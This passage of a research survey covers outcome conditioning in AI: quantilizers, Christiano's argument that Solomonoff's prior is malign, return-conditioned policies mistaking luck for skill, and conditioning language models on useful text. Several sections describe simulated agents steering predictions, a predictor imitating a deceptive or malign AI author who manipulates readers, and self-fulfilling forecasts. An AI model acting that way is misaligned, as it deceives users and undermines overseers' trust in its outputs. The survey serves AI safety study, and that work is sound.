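| All adults | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 50% | 55% |

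Widening the group from the manager to the whole profession makes excellent plans ten times as common and fraud a thousand times as common. Widening it again to all adults makes excellent plans rarer and fraud even more common, since most adults have never sold anything for a living. Real figures could be quite different, but as in Venn's examples, the statistics alone don't show which group to use.

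Restricting the group to the top tenth of salespeople by results is already a selection of up to 3.3 bits, and it favors anyone who cheated to get there. If a quantilizer with q = 0.01 then selects from this group, fraud could become up to 1,000 times as common as it is among salespeople in general, although the designers would calculate a limit of 100 times.

Human demonstrations reflect the situations people were in as much as the people themselves, and in those situations competitors, customers and regulators were reacting to other people. A base measure keeps an agent close to familiar situations if the agent's own actions are the main thing that could take it away from them. That might be true of the only powerful AI in existence, but it is less plausible if many such agents are acting at once, because each then faces circumstances that the demonstrations never covered.

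Designers must also decide how finely to describe an action. Many human plans hand a choice to an optimization program, and the 1/q limit then covers the decision to use the program but not what the program does. For the limit to cover those details, the agent must sample them from the human measure too, which requires much more data.

### Weighting actions by impact

Another proposal, which doesn't require modeling people, gives actions less weight the greater their estimated impact. The suggested measure of impact is an attainable utility penalty, which is based on how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Gaining power changes that ability for nearly every goal, so this weighting would reduce the weight of the power-seeking actions in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem.

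Designers could instead train an ordinary agent on its reward minus the same penalty. The person who proposed the weighting thought a quantilizer might be safer because it would be mild inside the algorithm as well as in its effects, and so might be less likely to produce a component that pursues goals of its own. They said they hadn't thought enough about how such an agent would behave.

The proposal still depends on a list of actions. If each unit of impact divides an action's weight by e, and dangerous actions have an impact of 10, then each dangerous action has about 1/22,000 of the weight of a harmless one. But if the list contains 100,000 dangerous actions for every harmless one, they still have 82% of the total weight. Designers could use a steeper penalty, but that would put more of the weight on doing nothing.

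Even with a good base measure, someone has to build a system that samples from it correctly. In 2026, a reader of the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, brought up quantilizers in reply to a proposal for training risk-averse AIs. One of the proposal's authors called quantilizers a cool idea, similar in spirit to the proposal, but thought that how to train one was still an open problem.

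### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff's prior, which dates from the 1960s, is the standard simplicity-weighted measure. *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, a forum question, gives the usual formula for the probability of a string of bits x:

P(x) = sum over all programs p that output x of 2^−|p|

Here |p| is the length of the program in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. No complete program in the language can be the beginning of a longer one, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. To predict the bit after 0101, one compares P(01010) with P(01011). If the first is three times as large, the next bit is 0 with probability 75%.

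The forum question is whether the formula favors simplicity twice, and it does so only once. Adding 1,000 meaningless bits to a 1,000-bit program gives about 2^1000 longer programs with the same output, so short programs would have an advantage even if all 2,000-bit programs had equal weight. But most of these copies don't count, because in a language of the required kind, bits that a program never reads aren't part of the program. The advantage from padding and the formula's preference for short programs are the same preference. Solomonoff's prior is what results from tossing a fair coin for every bit of a program, so it is a uniform measure over the input to a computer, which is the sort of measure that the bit-budget argument needs.

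The prior has two well-known drawbacks. It depends on the programming language, and changing the language can multiply a string's probability by a large constant. It is also uncomputable, because no general method can tell which programs will ever produce an output. But interest in it has revived, and Sterkenburg (2026) reports that researchers regularly suggest it may help explain modern deep learning.

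Used directly as a measure over actions, Solomonoff's prior favors short plans, whether or not they are harmful. It is more attractive as a predictor, because with enough data about the world or about what people do, it will predict almost as well as the best program. A designer could then condition its predictions on a desired outcome.

### Christiano's argument that agents could steer the prior

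In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that these predictions might not be safe to use. Some very short programs simulate worlds, and some of those worlds could contain intelligent life. If the inhabitants of one worked out that their world was a simple program, they would know that their behavior affected Solomonoff's prior. They might then arrange for their world to output accurate predictions of someone else's observations, and change the predictions when an important decision depended on them.

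*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains why such a roundabout program might have a high weight. Suppose the task is to predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and their surroundings, but it has to contain a detailed description of both. Another simulates the whole universe from the beginning, which may take fewer bits because the starting conditions are simpler. The prior doesn't penalize its enormously long running time. But the program also has to locate the person's typing in all of space and time, which takes many more bits. A program that simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants are looking for important predictions to influence, might locate the typing in fewer bits.

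Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Programmers have written the rules in as little as 6 bytes. Xu guesses that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life needs about 8 bytes and a rule for reading the output about 2, for a total of perhaps 16 bytes, with a reasonable range of 10 to 1,000. By comparison, Xu thinks the observations leading up to an important decision contain at least a million bytes.

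The inhabitants would also have an advantage over a general-purpose predictor because they would care only about predictions they could use. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favors the inhabitants' own world, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Concentrating on those cases would give the inhabitants an advantage of a factor of a billion to a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits. All these numbers are guesses, and the one for the starting pattern is especially uncertain because nobody has seen intelligence evolve in the Game of Life.

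One objection is that a program whose predictions are honest at first and manipulated later must be longer than one whose predictions are always honest. Xu replies that the program contains the physics of a simple world, and the inhabitants of that world decide to cheat, so the program needs no instruction to cheat.

Outcome conditioning would make the problem worse, because such programs would gain weight whenever they predicted the wanted outcome more confidently than honest programs did. Christiano thought that they could plausibly start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the relevant weight. The ratio bound applies to programs as well as to plans, so with a selection strength of 20 or 30 bits, it no longer rules out that these programs control the result.

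### Can the simulated agents find the output?

*Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* (2021) argues that the inhabitants couldn't carry out this plan. In its model of a computer, the simulated world occupies one set of tapes and the output goes to another, which the inhabitants can't read. The instructions for writing output are independent of the instructions that run the world. A machine with ten internal states might have 80 such output instructions, each of which could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That leaves 3^80 possibilities, about 10^38, and nothing in the inhabitants' world helps them tell which one their machine uses. For every machine that writes a 1 in response to what they do, an equally likely one writes a 0.

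The response also argues that the inhabitants would have little reason to interfere. If they believe that someone keeps running their world because its output has been accurate, a false prediction could end it, so their safest course is to carry on as usual.

Christiano replied that the inhabitants don't need to know the output rule. Their message only has to be easier to read than the honest alternative, a particular camera on Earth. He supposed that one output rule in 2^1000 reads the camera, while one in 2^600 reads the most energetic events in the universe, which an advanced civilization could control. The civilization would then have a 400-bit advantage. It could also send its message in many other ways at once, for example in the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter.

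Christiano's answer to the symmetry between 0 and 1 is convincing. The inhabitants would send a whole sequence, consisting of the observations so far followed by the bit they want someone to predict. A machine that reads their signals the wrong way round gives wrong output from the first bit, so the data eliminate it and leave only machines that read the signals correctly. This doesn't address the response's other point, that a program could favor worlds with important decisions directly, without waiting for life to evolve. Both sides rely on intuition about whether that program is shorter.

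### Replies from 2024 and 2025

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) starts from the fact that Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable. The inhabitants of a computable world can't calculate it or simulate anyone who uses it, even though they could influence it. They could simulate someone using a practical approximation, but anyone who wanted an answer in a reasonable time would choose an approximation that favors fast programs. The inhabitants couldn't influence such an approximation, because a program that simulates a whole universe to make one prediction is extremely slow.

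One reply is that influence doesn't require a full simulation. An expert who is one of ten advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. That is reasonable, but the agents would still need a way to predict that takes less computation than the system they are trying to fool. This may be possible with real learning algorithms, which are rarely as efficient as they could be. The argument then depends on the details of those algorithms, which Solomonoff's prior does little to describe.

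Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, gives an argument that doesn't use the Solomonoff prior. In the paper's example, people ask an honest, superintelligent predictor whether their president will be satisfied in ten years if they go to war with an alien civilization, and whether the president will be satisfied if they give in to its demands. War would normally turn out better. But the predictor calculates that for every real decision of this kind there are millions of simulated ones, run by civilizations that want to influence such predictions. It also calculates that most of these civilizations have values closer to the aliens'. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation whose owners will make concessions look successful, so it recommends concessions.

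Matolcsi argues that the people should have asked about expected value instead of probability. If there are a million simulated decisions for every real one, but the real one matters a billion times as much as each simulated one, the real decision accounts for 99.9% of what is at stake. The example shows that a predictor's credences could be a bad base measure even if the predictor is honest and reasons well. Matolcsi adds that probably none of this matters in the real world, at least in the medium term.

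*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) is by a former skeptic who now takes the argument more seriously. Solomonoff's prior models the predictor as outside the world, so it gives observations made by a computer or a living thing no more weight than data from the inside of a star. A hypothesis about simulators who care only about decision-makers picks out inhabited planets with a short description. It wouldn't have this advantage if the prior included the assumption that the predictor is part of the world.

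According to the essay, the simulators' world would need simple physics, intelligent life that evolves fairly early, a lot of spare computing power, and inhabitants who care about influencing other universes. Every important decision that passes without interference counts against the hypothesis, although this evidence might accumulate slowly. The author guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. One commenter prefers to limit both the length and the running time of programs, which makes the prior computable and keeps similar guarantees about its errors. Another objects that such a limit would usually exclude the true physics of our universe, which is very slow to simulate.

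### Is prediction itself the problem?

Some researchers attribute Christiano's problem to the model that training finds, not to prediction as a goal. A model that predicted everything it encountered as well as possible couldn't manipulate anyone, because any distortion would make some prediction worse. Different versions of Solomonoff's prior make different predictions, and the version that best predicts real data would be one that the simulated agents didn't control.

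That version is hard to recognize. Agents who wanted to influence a decision would predict accurately during training and testing and wait until the decision arrived. With unlimited data of the right kind, their programs would lose out as soon as they made a false prediction, but a single false prediction at the right moment might be enough to influence the decision.

Critics of this view reply that "predict well" isn't a complete goal. Before anyone has seen the future, the best prediction depends on a prior, so a designer who specifies Solomonoff's prior has specified its flaws too. They also argue that if people act on its predictions, even a perfect predictor can be accurate by making self-fulfilling ones. A loss function that only counts errors would reward these as much as accurate predictions that don't influence the outcome.

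## Policies conditioned on high reward, and mistaking luck for skill, 2018 to 2022

Outcome conditioning also needs probabilities for things the agent doesn't control, such as the weather and other people's decisions. If the base measure covers these chance events as well as the agent's actions, conditioning on success raises the probability of good luck along with that of good actions. The system may then choose an action that works only with luck it won't have.

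### Control as inference

In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) explains the mathematics of planning as inference. Each step of a plan is either "optimal" or not, and is optimal with probability e^r, where r is the reward for that step. For this to be a probability, rewards must never be above zero, which a designer can arrange by subtracting a constant. The planner conditions on every step being optimal, which multiplies the base probability of each future by e raised to its total reward. Levine uses a uniform base measure over actions and notes that a designer can build any other base measure into the reward.

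This works well when each action has only one possible result. When results are random, conditioning changes their probabilities too. Suppose an agent can choose a safe action that always pays 1, or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise loses 10. The gamble's average payoff is −9.8. Let V be the value of the state that follows an action, and let E stand for the average over the states that might follow. Conditioning on optimality gives an action the value

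reward + log E[e^V]

For the gamble, this is log(0.01 × e^10 + 0.99 × e^−10), or about 5.4, compared with 1 for the safe action. The planner therefore gambles 98.8% of the time. The excellent result dominates the average even though the heavy loss is 99 times as likely.

Levine explains that this planner in effect assumes it has some control over the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to actions. The repair is to hold the dynamics fixed at their true probabilities and let only the choice of actions change. The value of an action then becomes

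reward + E[V]

The repaired planner maximizes expected reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The gamble is now worth −9.8, and the planner chooses it about once in 49,000 decisions.

Gentler reweighting also shrinks the error, but it weakens selection. If the designer divides all rewards by 10, the original planner gambles 26% of the time and the repaired one 25%.

### Policies that take a wanted return as input

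Levine's repair requires a designer to separate the agent's choices from the world's chance events. This is harder when a single model learns from records that mix the two, as in several systems from 2019 onward. These systems train a policy, a rule for choosing actions, on recorded episodes. For each step of an episode, the training program computes the return, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end, and trains the model to predict the recorded action from the situation and the return. Even a bad episode is useful for training, as an example of how to get a low return. To use the model, someone enters a high return and carries out the actions it predicts.

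*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed this approach, in which rewards are an input to the model instead of something it predicts. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned it into a working algorithm. The agent starts with random episodes, trains on the best ones it has seen, and then tries for returns between the average return of those episodes and one standard deviation above it. It solved a simulated moon landing about as well as the learning algorithm DQN, and did better than two standard methods at dodging fireballs in a video game. It was slower than the other methods at balancing a double pendulum. On the moon landing, the returns that one trained agent achieved had a correlation of about 0.98 with the returns requested.

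In the same month, *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) compared policies conditioned on the return with policies conditioned on the advantage, which is the return minus what an average run from the same situation would earn. The advantage version did much better on all four benchmark tasks, though both lagged behind the best reinforcement learning methods.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained the type of network behind GPT language models using only existing records. After each step, their program subtracts the reward just received from the target return. They compared Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading method that estimates the average return of each action. On Atari games, scored so that a professional player gets 100, Decision Transformer beat CQL at Breakout (268 to 211) and Seaquest (2.5 to 1.7).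 It narrowly lost at Pong (106 to 112) and did far worse at Qbert (15 to 104). Across nine simulated walking and running tests, it averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for imitating all the records.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) show in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that, with unlimited data, these models learn exactly the conditioning formula. In that formula, the base measure over actions is whatever behavior produced the records, and the probability of the return given the action includes all the luck in those records.

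### The gamble under different targets

Suppose the records contain the safe action and the gamble equally often. Conditioning on different returns gives these results:

| Wanted return | Probability under the base measure | Gambles after conditioning | Actual average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | 50% | −4.4 |
| At least 1 | 50.5% | 1% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 100% | −9.8 |

A modest target helps a great deal, but the ambitious target of 10 is worse than no target. Only gambles ever return 10, so a model conditioned on 10 always gambles. The conditioned distribution also contains only wins, although 99% of the model's real gambles will lose.

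Someone who owes 10 by tonight and has no use for a smaller sum should take the gamble. But conditioning on a return of 10 treats a return of 1 and a loss of 10 as equally bad, which is rarely what a designer wants.

Conditioning on the advantage doesn't solve the problem if the program calculates it from the return actually received. An average run earns −4.4, so a winning gamble still has a higher advantage (14.4) than the safe action (5.4).

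Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler method that imitates only the recorded episodes with the highest returns. Decision Transformer was competitive with the best version of this method on most tasks. Carey built quantilizers in the same way, but with a proxy reward. In the gambling example, the best 0.5% of episodes are all winning gambles, so an agent that imitates them always gambles. If it imitates the best 10%, it gambles 5% of the time. Taylor's quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility instead of by how individual episodes turned out, so it puts the safe action first and never gambles for any q up to 0.5. Both methods limit each action's probability to at most 1/q times its base probability, so the same cost bound applies to both.

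### Bad luck partway through

The ratio bound limits real harm if an agent makes one choice before any chance events occur. Each action becomes at most 1/P(O) times as likely, and the harm that follows from it does not change. The bound can fail if the agent sees some of the chance events and then conditions on success again.

Suppose that demand is strong in half of all quarters, when every sales plan reaches the target, and weak in the other half, when only fraudulent plans do. One plan in 1,000 is fraudulent. The base probability of reaching the target is 50.05%, so by the ratio bound, the fraud rate can rise to at most 0.2%. A planner that chooses before it learns the demand stays within this limit, but one that learns the demand first commits fraud in every weak quarter, or about half of all quarters.

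The discrepancy arises because conditioning on success over whole futures nearly eliminates weak quarters, but in reality they remain just as common. The bound still holds within a weak quarter, but success there has a probability of only one in 1,000, so the bound allows fraud to rise to 100%. Decision Transformer could behave similarly. If early rewards are low, the target for the remaining steps stays high, and the model takes whatever actions preceded such a recovery in its training data.

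### Experiments on luck, and a repair

Schmidhuber and Srivastava's group both recognized in 2019 that randomness was a problem. Srivastava and colleagues warned that the actions in an episode that achieved a return may not be the best way to achieve it. They suggested that their tests went well because an agent can often react to a surprise and recover. Schmidhuber proposed using expected rewards as the input instead of the rewards actually received. His alternative was to keep the actual rewards but also give the model the current time step, so that "a few lucky past experiences" wouldn't mislead it.

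Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested the problem directly, since most earlier benchmarks had little or no randomness. They used three tasks, each with a maximum average score of 1:

- **Gambling**: one action always pays 1, and two others pay random amounts. The records come from an agent that chose at random.
- **Connect Four**: the opponent plays perfectly, except that it sometimes (20% of the time) fails to block the rightmost column. Half the records come from a strong player and half from one that only ever drops pieces in that column.
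- **2048**: a shortened version of the sliding-tile puzzle, in which new tiles appear in random places. The player scores 1 for making a tile worth 128.

In the gambling task, one of the risky actions returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A model conditioned on a return of 1 picks this action a third of the time and the safe action two-thirds, for an average return of −0.17. More data can't correct this, because the two actions do occur in those proportions among episodes that returned 1.

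ESPER, Paster and colleagues' fix, replaces each episode's return with an average over similar episodes. One network sorts the episodes into clusters, and a second network uses the cluster label to help predict what the environment will do next. The first network is trained to produce labels that help predict the agent's actions but don't improve the second network's predictions. Lucky and unlucky episodes with the same behavior should therefore end up in the same cluster. ESPER then calculates each cluster's average return and trains a policy conditioned on that average. In the example with the 10-point gamble, all the gambles would get an average of −9.8, so conditioning on the highest average would select the safe action.

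The table gives the best score each method achieved:

| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The 0.80 for Connect Four may be a mistake. Elsewhere the paper reports a score of no more than 0.2 for return conditioning on this task, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. ESPER clearly did better on the other two tasks. On 2048, return conditioning did no better with all 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of them.

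Paster and colleagues also prove that a policy of this kind can reliably achieve a goal only if conditioning on the goal leaves the probabilities of chance events unchanged, given everything that has happened so far. Their first proof considered only the latest state. Other researchers found a counterexample, and the corrected theorem requires a policy that remembers the whole episode. In practice, ESPER needs a fairly good model of the world, and training its two networks against each other can be unstable.

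### When return conditioning works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a guarantee for return conditioning under three conditions. The wanted return must have a probability of at least α under the base measure. The world must be nearly deterministic, so that each step departs from its usual result with a probability of at most ε. The target must also fall by the reward received at each step, as it does in Decision Transformer. If an episode has H steps and each pays between 0 and 1, then

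wanted return − actual average return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

The ratio bound explains the main term. The chance that an unusual event happens in an episode is at most ε × H. Conditioning on an outcome with probability α can multiply that chance by up to 1/α, and an agent that relies on an unusual event can lose up to H. In a ten-step task with ε = 0.1%, the agent falls short by at most 1.2 points if one recorded episode in ten achieved the wanted return. If only one in 1,000 did, the limit is about 100 points, which is uninformative because the maximum return is 10. Return conditioning is therefore fairly safe when success is much more common than unusual events.

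Choosing a better target doesn't always help. In one example, a good action earns a reward of 1 with probability 99% but makes up only 1% of the records. A bad action makes up the other 99% and gives that reward with probability 1%. The records therefore contain about as many successes from one action as from the other, so a model conditioned on success picks each half the time and averages 0.5, while always picking the good action would average 0.99.

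Return conditioning can also fail when the environment has no randomness, because its choice of first move depends on how well the recorded behavior followed that move up. In another example, one first move leads to a richer place, where the right move earns 1 point per step but the recorded behavior makes it only 10% of the time. The other leads to a poorer place, where the right move earns half a point and the recorded behavior makes it half the time. Earning 5 points takes five right moves in the richer place, with a probability of about one in 100,000, and ten in the poorer place, with a probability of about one in 1,000. A model conditioned on 5 points therefore favors the poorer place. It would favor the richer place only if conditioned on a return that the poorer place can't produce, and in a 20-step task, fewer than one recorded episode in ten billion has such a return.

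Methods that estimate the value of each step avoid this problem because they can join the good beginning of one episode to the good end of another, which researchers call stitching. In tests by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, these methods clearly beat return conditioning on simulated mazes that require stitching. Return conditioning did better with a good but small dataset of 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that return conditioning is an excellent choice for suitable tasks but unlikely to be a general solution.

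Return conditioning is still used. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same formula to several kinds of return at once, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a chapter on Decision Transformers that calls stitching "the central limitation". A newer network still has the luck problem if it learns to condition on individual returns in a random world. The problem largely disappears when a fixed checker marks a finished answer, as in much training of reasoning models, because the same answer would pass again.

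### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A related error occurs when the recorded behavior depended on facts the agent can't see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, but not on the prize's location, predicts that the expert will choose each box half the time and that the chosen box will always contain the prize.

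The model picks box 1 at random, then treats the choice as though the expert had made it. An expert would open box 1 only if it held the prize, so the model's probability that the prize is there rises from 50% to 100%. The same would have happened with box 2. The actual chance of finding a frog is still 50%.

The remedy uses Pearl's distinction between observing and intervening, and treats the model's own action as an intervention. The expert's choice is evidence about where the prize is, but the model's own choice isn't, so the model can learn only from what happens next. With θ for the location of the prize, a for the chosen box and do(a) for an intervention,

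P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1, but P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 1/2

ESPER's averages wouldn't correct this error, because averaging removes the effect of luck but not the effect of the expert's hidden knowledge. In the expert's records, every opened box contains the prize, so the average for either box is perfect.

The error grows over repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25% of the time. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model that imitates the expert plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, by three. But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice multiplies those odds by six. The odds therefore double, and the model becomes more likely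 to play machine 3 again even though it lost.

The model that conditioned on its own actions settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs of twenty plays each. When actions were treated as interventions, the model was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the pattern follows from the arithmetic.

Ortega and colleagues say the same error affects planners that condition on a goal. The planner chooses the goal, but conditioning treats it as evidence about the world. A farm planner that conditions on a good harvest will raise its estimate of the chance of rain, and may then choose crops for a wet year.

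To train a model to treat its own actions as interventions, Ortega and colleagues let it act, then have the expert say what they would have done in the same position. Training rewards the model for predicting the expert's action, while the episode continues from the model's own. This requires an expert who is available during training and knows the hidden facts. In 2021, the problem was still unsolved for training on a fixed set of records, and adding more records of the same kind wouldn't solve it. If the model's observations reveal the hidden facts, though, conditioning and intervening give the same answer, so no correction is needed.

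Every word a language model writes is an action. A model trained on human text has learned that a confident statement is often evidence that the writer knew something. If the model writes such a statement and reads it back, it may treat its own guess as evidence. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that it's tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers the next time the customer asks. They add that if a developer puts a model's output into the training data, retraining will reinforce the model's mistakes.

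## Conditioning predictive models on useful text, 2022 to 2026

A language model's base measure is the probability distribution over text that it learns in pretraining, the first stage of training, by predicting text that mostly came from people. A prompt conditions that distribution. If the prompt is the opening of a good research paper, the model samples a likely continuation. Some researchers hoped to get useful work from powerful models this way without giving them goals. Whether this is safe depends on who or what the model predicts could have written the text.

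### A good person attempting the task

Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) uses a language model to supply the trusted base measure for a quantilizer. In the prompt, a writer describes themselves as a good person who wants to accomplish a certain task and introduces their plan, which the model then writes. A single sample should be about as safe and useful as a plan from a random good person. It almost certainly won't lead to a world takeover or solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because such people very rarely write plans that do either. The plan might still come from someone who only thinks they are good, since that person would describe themselves in the same way.

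If the model is prompted to simulate a good and extremely capable person, its plans get better and somewhat riskier. For example, it might simulate a biologist whose very beneficial invention also makes engineered pandemics easier, as a real biologist's might. Drawing many samples and keeping the best selects more strongly for good plans. The best plan might be one that would come from a biologist more capable than any now alive, or from the same extremely capable biologist on the best day of their life. It might also be what a deceptive AI would write while posing as a good human biologist.

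Jermyn concludes that quantilizing adds little to a generative model, because it makes the model more useful only by making it more dangerous. It also takes a lot of computing power, since ten bits of selection require about 1,000 samples, and that power might be better used on a larger model.

A commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that don't start from a generative model, not safer than the generative model they sample from. The same commenter worried less about the filtering than about whether the training text was safe. Another commenter pointed out that the quantilizer's guarantee requires a limit on hidden costs, and Jermyn doubted that any useful limit exists.

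A third commenter suggested raising the standard of normal work gradually by feeding the model's output back into its training data. Developers would keep asking for the work of a pretty good biologist, and what counted as pretty good would rise as the output improved. Jermyn preferred this to asking for superhuman work directly, because the model might never switch suddenly from predicting human-like authors to predicting AI-like ones. But there could also be a continuous path from an average person to a very dangerous model.

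The ratio bound partly supports that doubt. If each new model learns only from the top 5% of the previous model's output, any kind of plan can become up to 20 times as common in each round and up to 3.2 million times as common after five rounds, even though no single round selects for anything unusual.

### Predicting what cameras would record

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops the proposal in much more detail. It treats a language model as a predictor of what a set of "cameras" would record. For a text model, the camera is the whole process by which events in the world lead people to write things, some of which are put online and then included in the training data. To predict the recordings well, the model needs some representation of the world behind them.

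Conditioning then works backward from a recording to its likely causes. If someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably there yesterday. The possible worlds come from the model's credences, not from physical chance, so the model resembles the Outcome Pump described in the base-rate objection. The result also depends on the model's background information. Given that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he moved home to his family, while a model with the information that he grew up there might infer an earthquake.

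Users can condition only on what the cameras would show, which may differ from the facts. If a predictor predicts that a camera will show a diamond in a vault, the diamond might be safe, or a thief might have put a screen in front of the camera. Claims in a document may also be false. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, a research organization, it wrote that the report presented a full solution. The added detail made a claim of success more likely, but not necessarily an actual solution.

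Adding more observations to the prompt can help, such as that the document stayed online for several days, that it didn't appear on April 1, and that experts signed statements endorsing it. Developers could also label all the training text with dates and web addresses, so that a user could ask for a page from a particular site in 2030. Without these labels, models may treat text dated in the future as fiction. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, though it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100.

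### Human or AI author?

The most serious problem that Hubinger and colleagues describe is that better work is more likely to come from an AI. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022.

Bayes' rule shows how the same thing could happen with research. As an illustration, suppose a predictor initially gives a paper a 99% chance of being written by a human and a 1% chance of being written by an AI. Suppose also that 10% of human papers and 50% of AI papers are competent, and that one in 100,000 human papers and one in 100 AI papers are exceptional.

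| Requested skill | Human author and skill | AI author and skill | Total | AI author, given the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.104 | 4.8% |
| Exceptional | 0.99 × 0.00001 = 0.0000099 | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 91% |

Asking for competence multiplies the odds of an AI author by 5, and asking for exceptional work multiplies them by 1,000. The selection strength rises from 3.3 bits to 13. The ratio bound limits the AI share to less than 10% at 3.3 bits, but allows any share at 13 bits.

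The worry about AI authors is that some would be malign and would publish impressive work to manipulate readers. The risk doesn't require such an AI to exist yet, because a good predictor assigns some probability to one existing now or in the future. The predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent either. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do, and whose advice nobody should trust. A clumsy imitation is presumably less dangerous than a real malign superintelligence, but users who expect sincere advice might still follow its advice.

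They also found a hint of the problem in practice. A version of GPT-3.5 wrote a short article about the future of AI and ended it by saying that an AI writer had written it. This is weak evidence about what pretraining alone does, because the model had already been trained further as an assistant, which may explain the remark.

### Eight remedies and their weaknesses

Hubinger and colleagues consider eight ways to keep a predictor from imitating a malign AI:

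| Remedy | How it might help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only proofs that a computer can check | A valid proof is valid whoever wrote it | Most useful work has no formal proof, and checkers can have flaws |
| Condition on a world with less AI, for example after a disaster at chip factories | There are fewer AI authors | A hidden AI could fake the evidence for such a world |
| Predict the past | Powerful AI was less likely then | Developers must give up recent data or ask about events that the model knows didn't happen |
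| Condition on safer ways of building AI | AI authors are more likely to be benign | Developers have to know which ways are safer |
| Ask the model what to condition on | People are more likely to solve this problem than the whole alignment problem | The answer could also come from an AI author |
| Run many short predictions in parallel | Each one asks for less | The risks add up, and no run can build on another |
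| Remove AI-written text from the training data | The model may learn that its cameras never record AI output | Some will slip through, and an AI could get people to write for it |
| Ask for less | Human authors stay likely | This rules out work beyond human ability |

As an extreme case of the second remedy, they suggest conditioning on a nuclear war that sets back civilization but leaves enough AI safety researchers alive to continue their work for a long time. But the predictor may assign some probability to a malign superintelligence that already exists and can fake any observation. Suppose this probability is one in a million. If honest people would produce the requested observations with a probability of one in 10,000, the hidden AI accounts for about 1% of the conditioned distribution. If honest people would produce them with a probability of only one in a million, the AI accounts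 for half, and at one in 100 million it accounts for 99%.

These figures limit the whole request to about 20 bits, including any conditions meant to make it safer. If the model assigns a suitable nuclear war a probability of one in 1,000, that condition alone uses about 10 bits. Predicting the past helps because the model would assign a lower probability to a hidden superintelligence at an earlier date.

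Short parallel runs stay within the budget only if nobody feeds the results of one run into the next. A year's research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so if it does appear overnight, it looks more like the work of an AI. If each run has an independent 0.1% chance of imitating a malign AI, then on average one run in every 1,000 will do so. The total risk is lower if the runs share the same uncertainty, so that either nearly all of them imitate a malign AI or nearly none do.

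Hubinger and colleagues accept that conditioning can't safely produce work beyond what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in about five years. They hope this will be enough to help align more powerful systems. They also advise users to ask for more advanced work in steps and stop when the results stop improving, because asking for more would add risk without benefit.

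This doesn't remove a circularity that they acknowledge. If malign AIs are unlikely to exist, a predictor is fairly safe to use, but then the world was fairly safe anyway. If such AIs are likely, a good predictor assigns them a higher probability and so imitates them more often. The approach reduces the overall danger only if the conditions in the prompt can keep the predictor from imitating malign AIs even when they are likely to exist.

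### Self-fulfilling predictions

A prediction can also affect the event it is about. If investors trust a model that predicts a fall in the stock market, they may sell their shares and cause the fall. Everyone might prefer that prices didn't fall, but each investor who hears the forecast is still better off selling.

Suppose that when a predictor forecasts a 10% chance of a crash, investors hold their shares and crashes happen 10% of the time. When it forecasts 95%, they sell and crashes happen 95% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but under the scoring rule that language models usually train on, the average penalty is 0.47 bits for the 10% forecast and 0.29 bits for the 95% forecast. A predictor that chose the forecast with the best expected score would therefore forecast a 95% chance of a crash.

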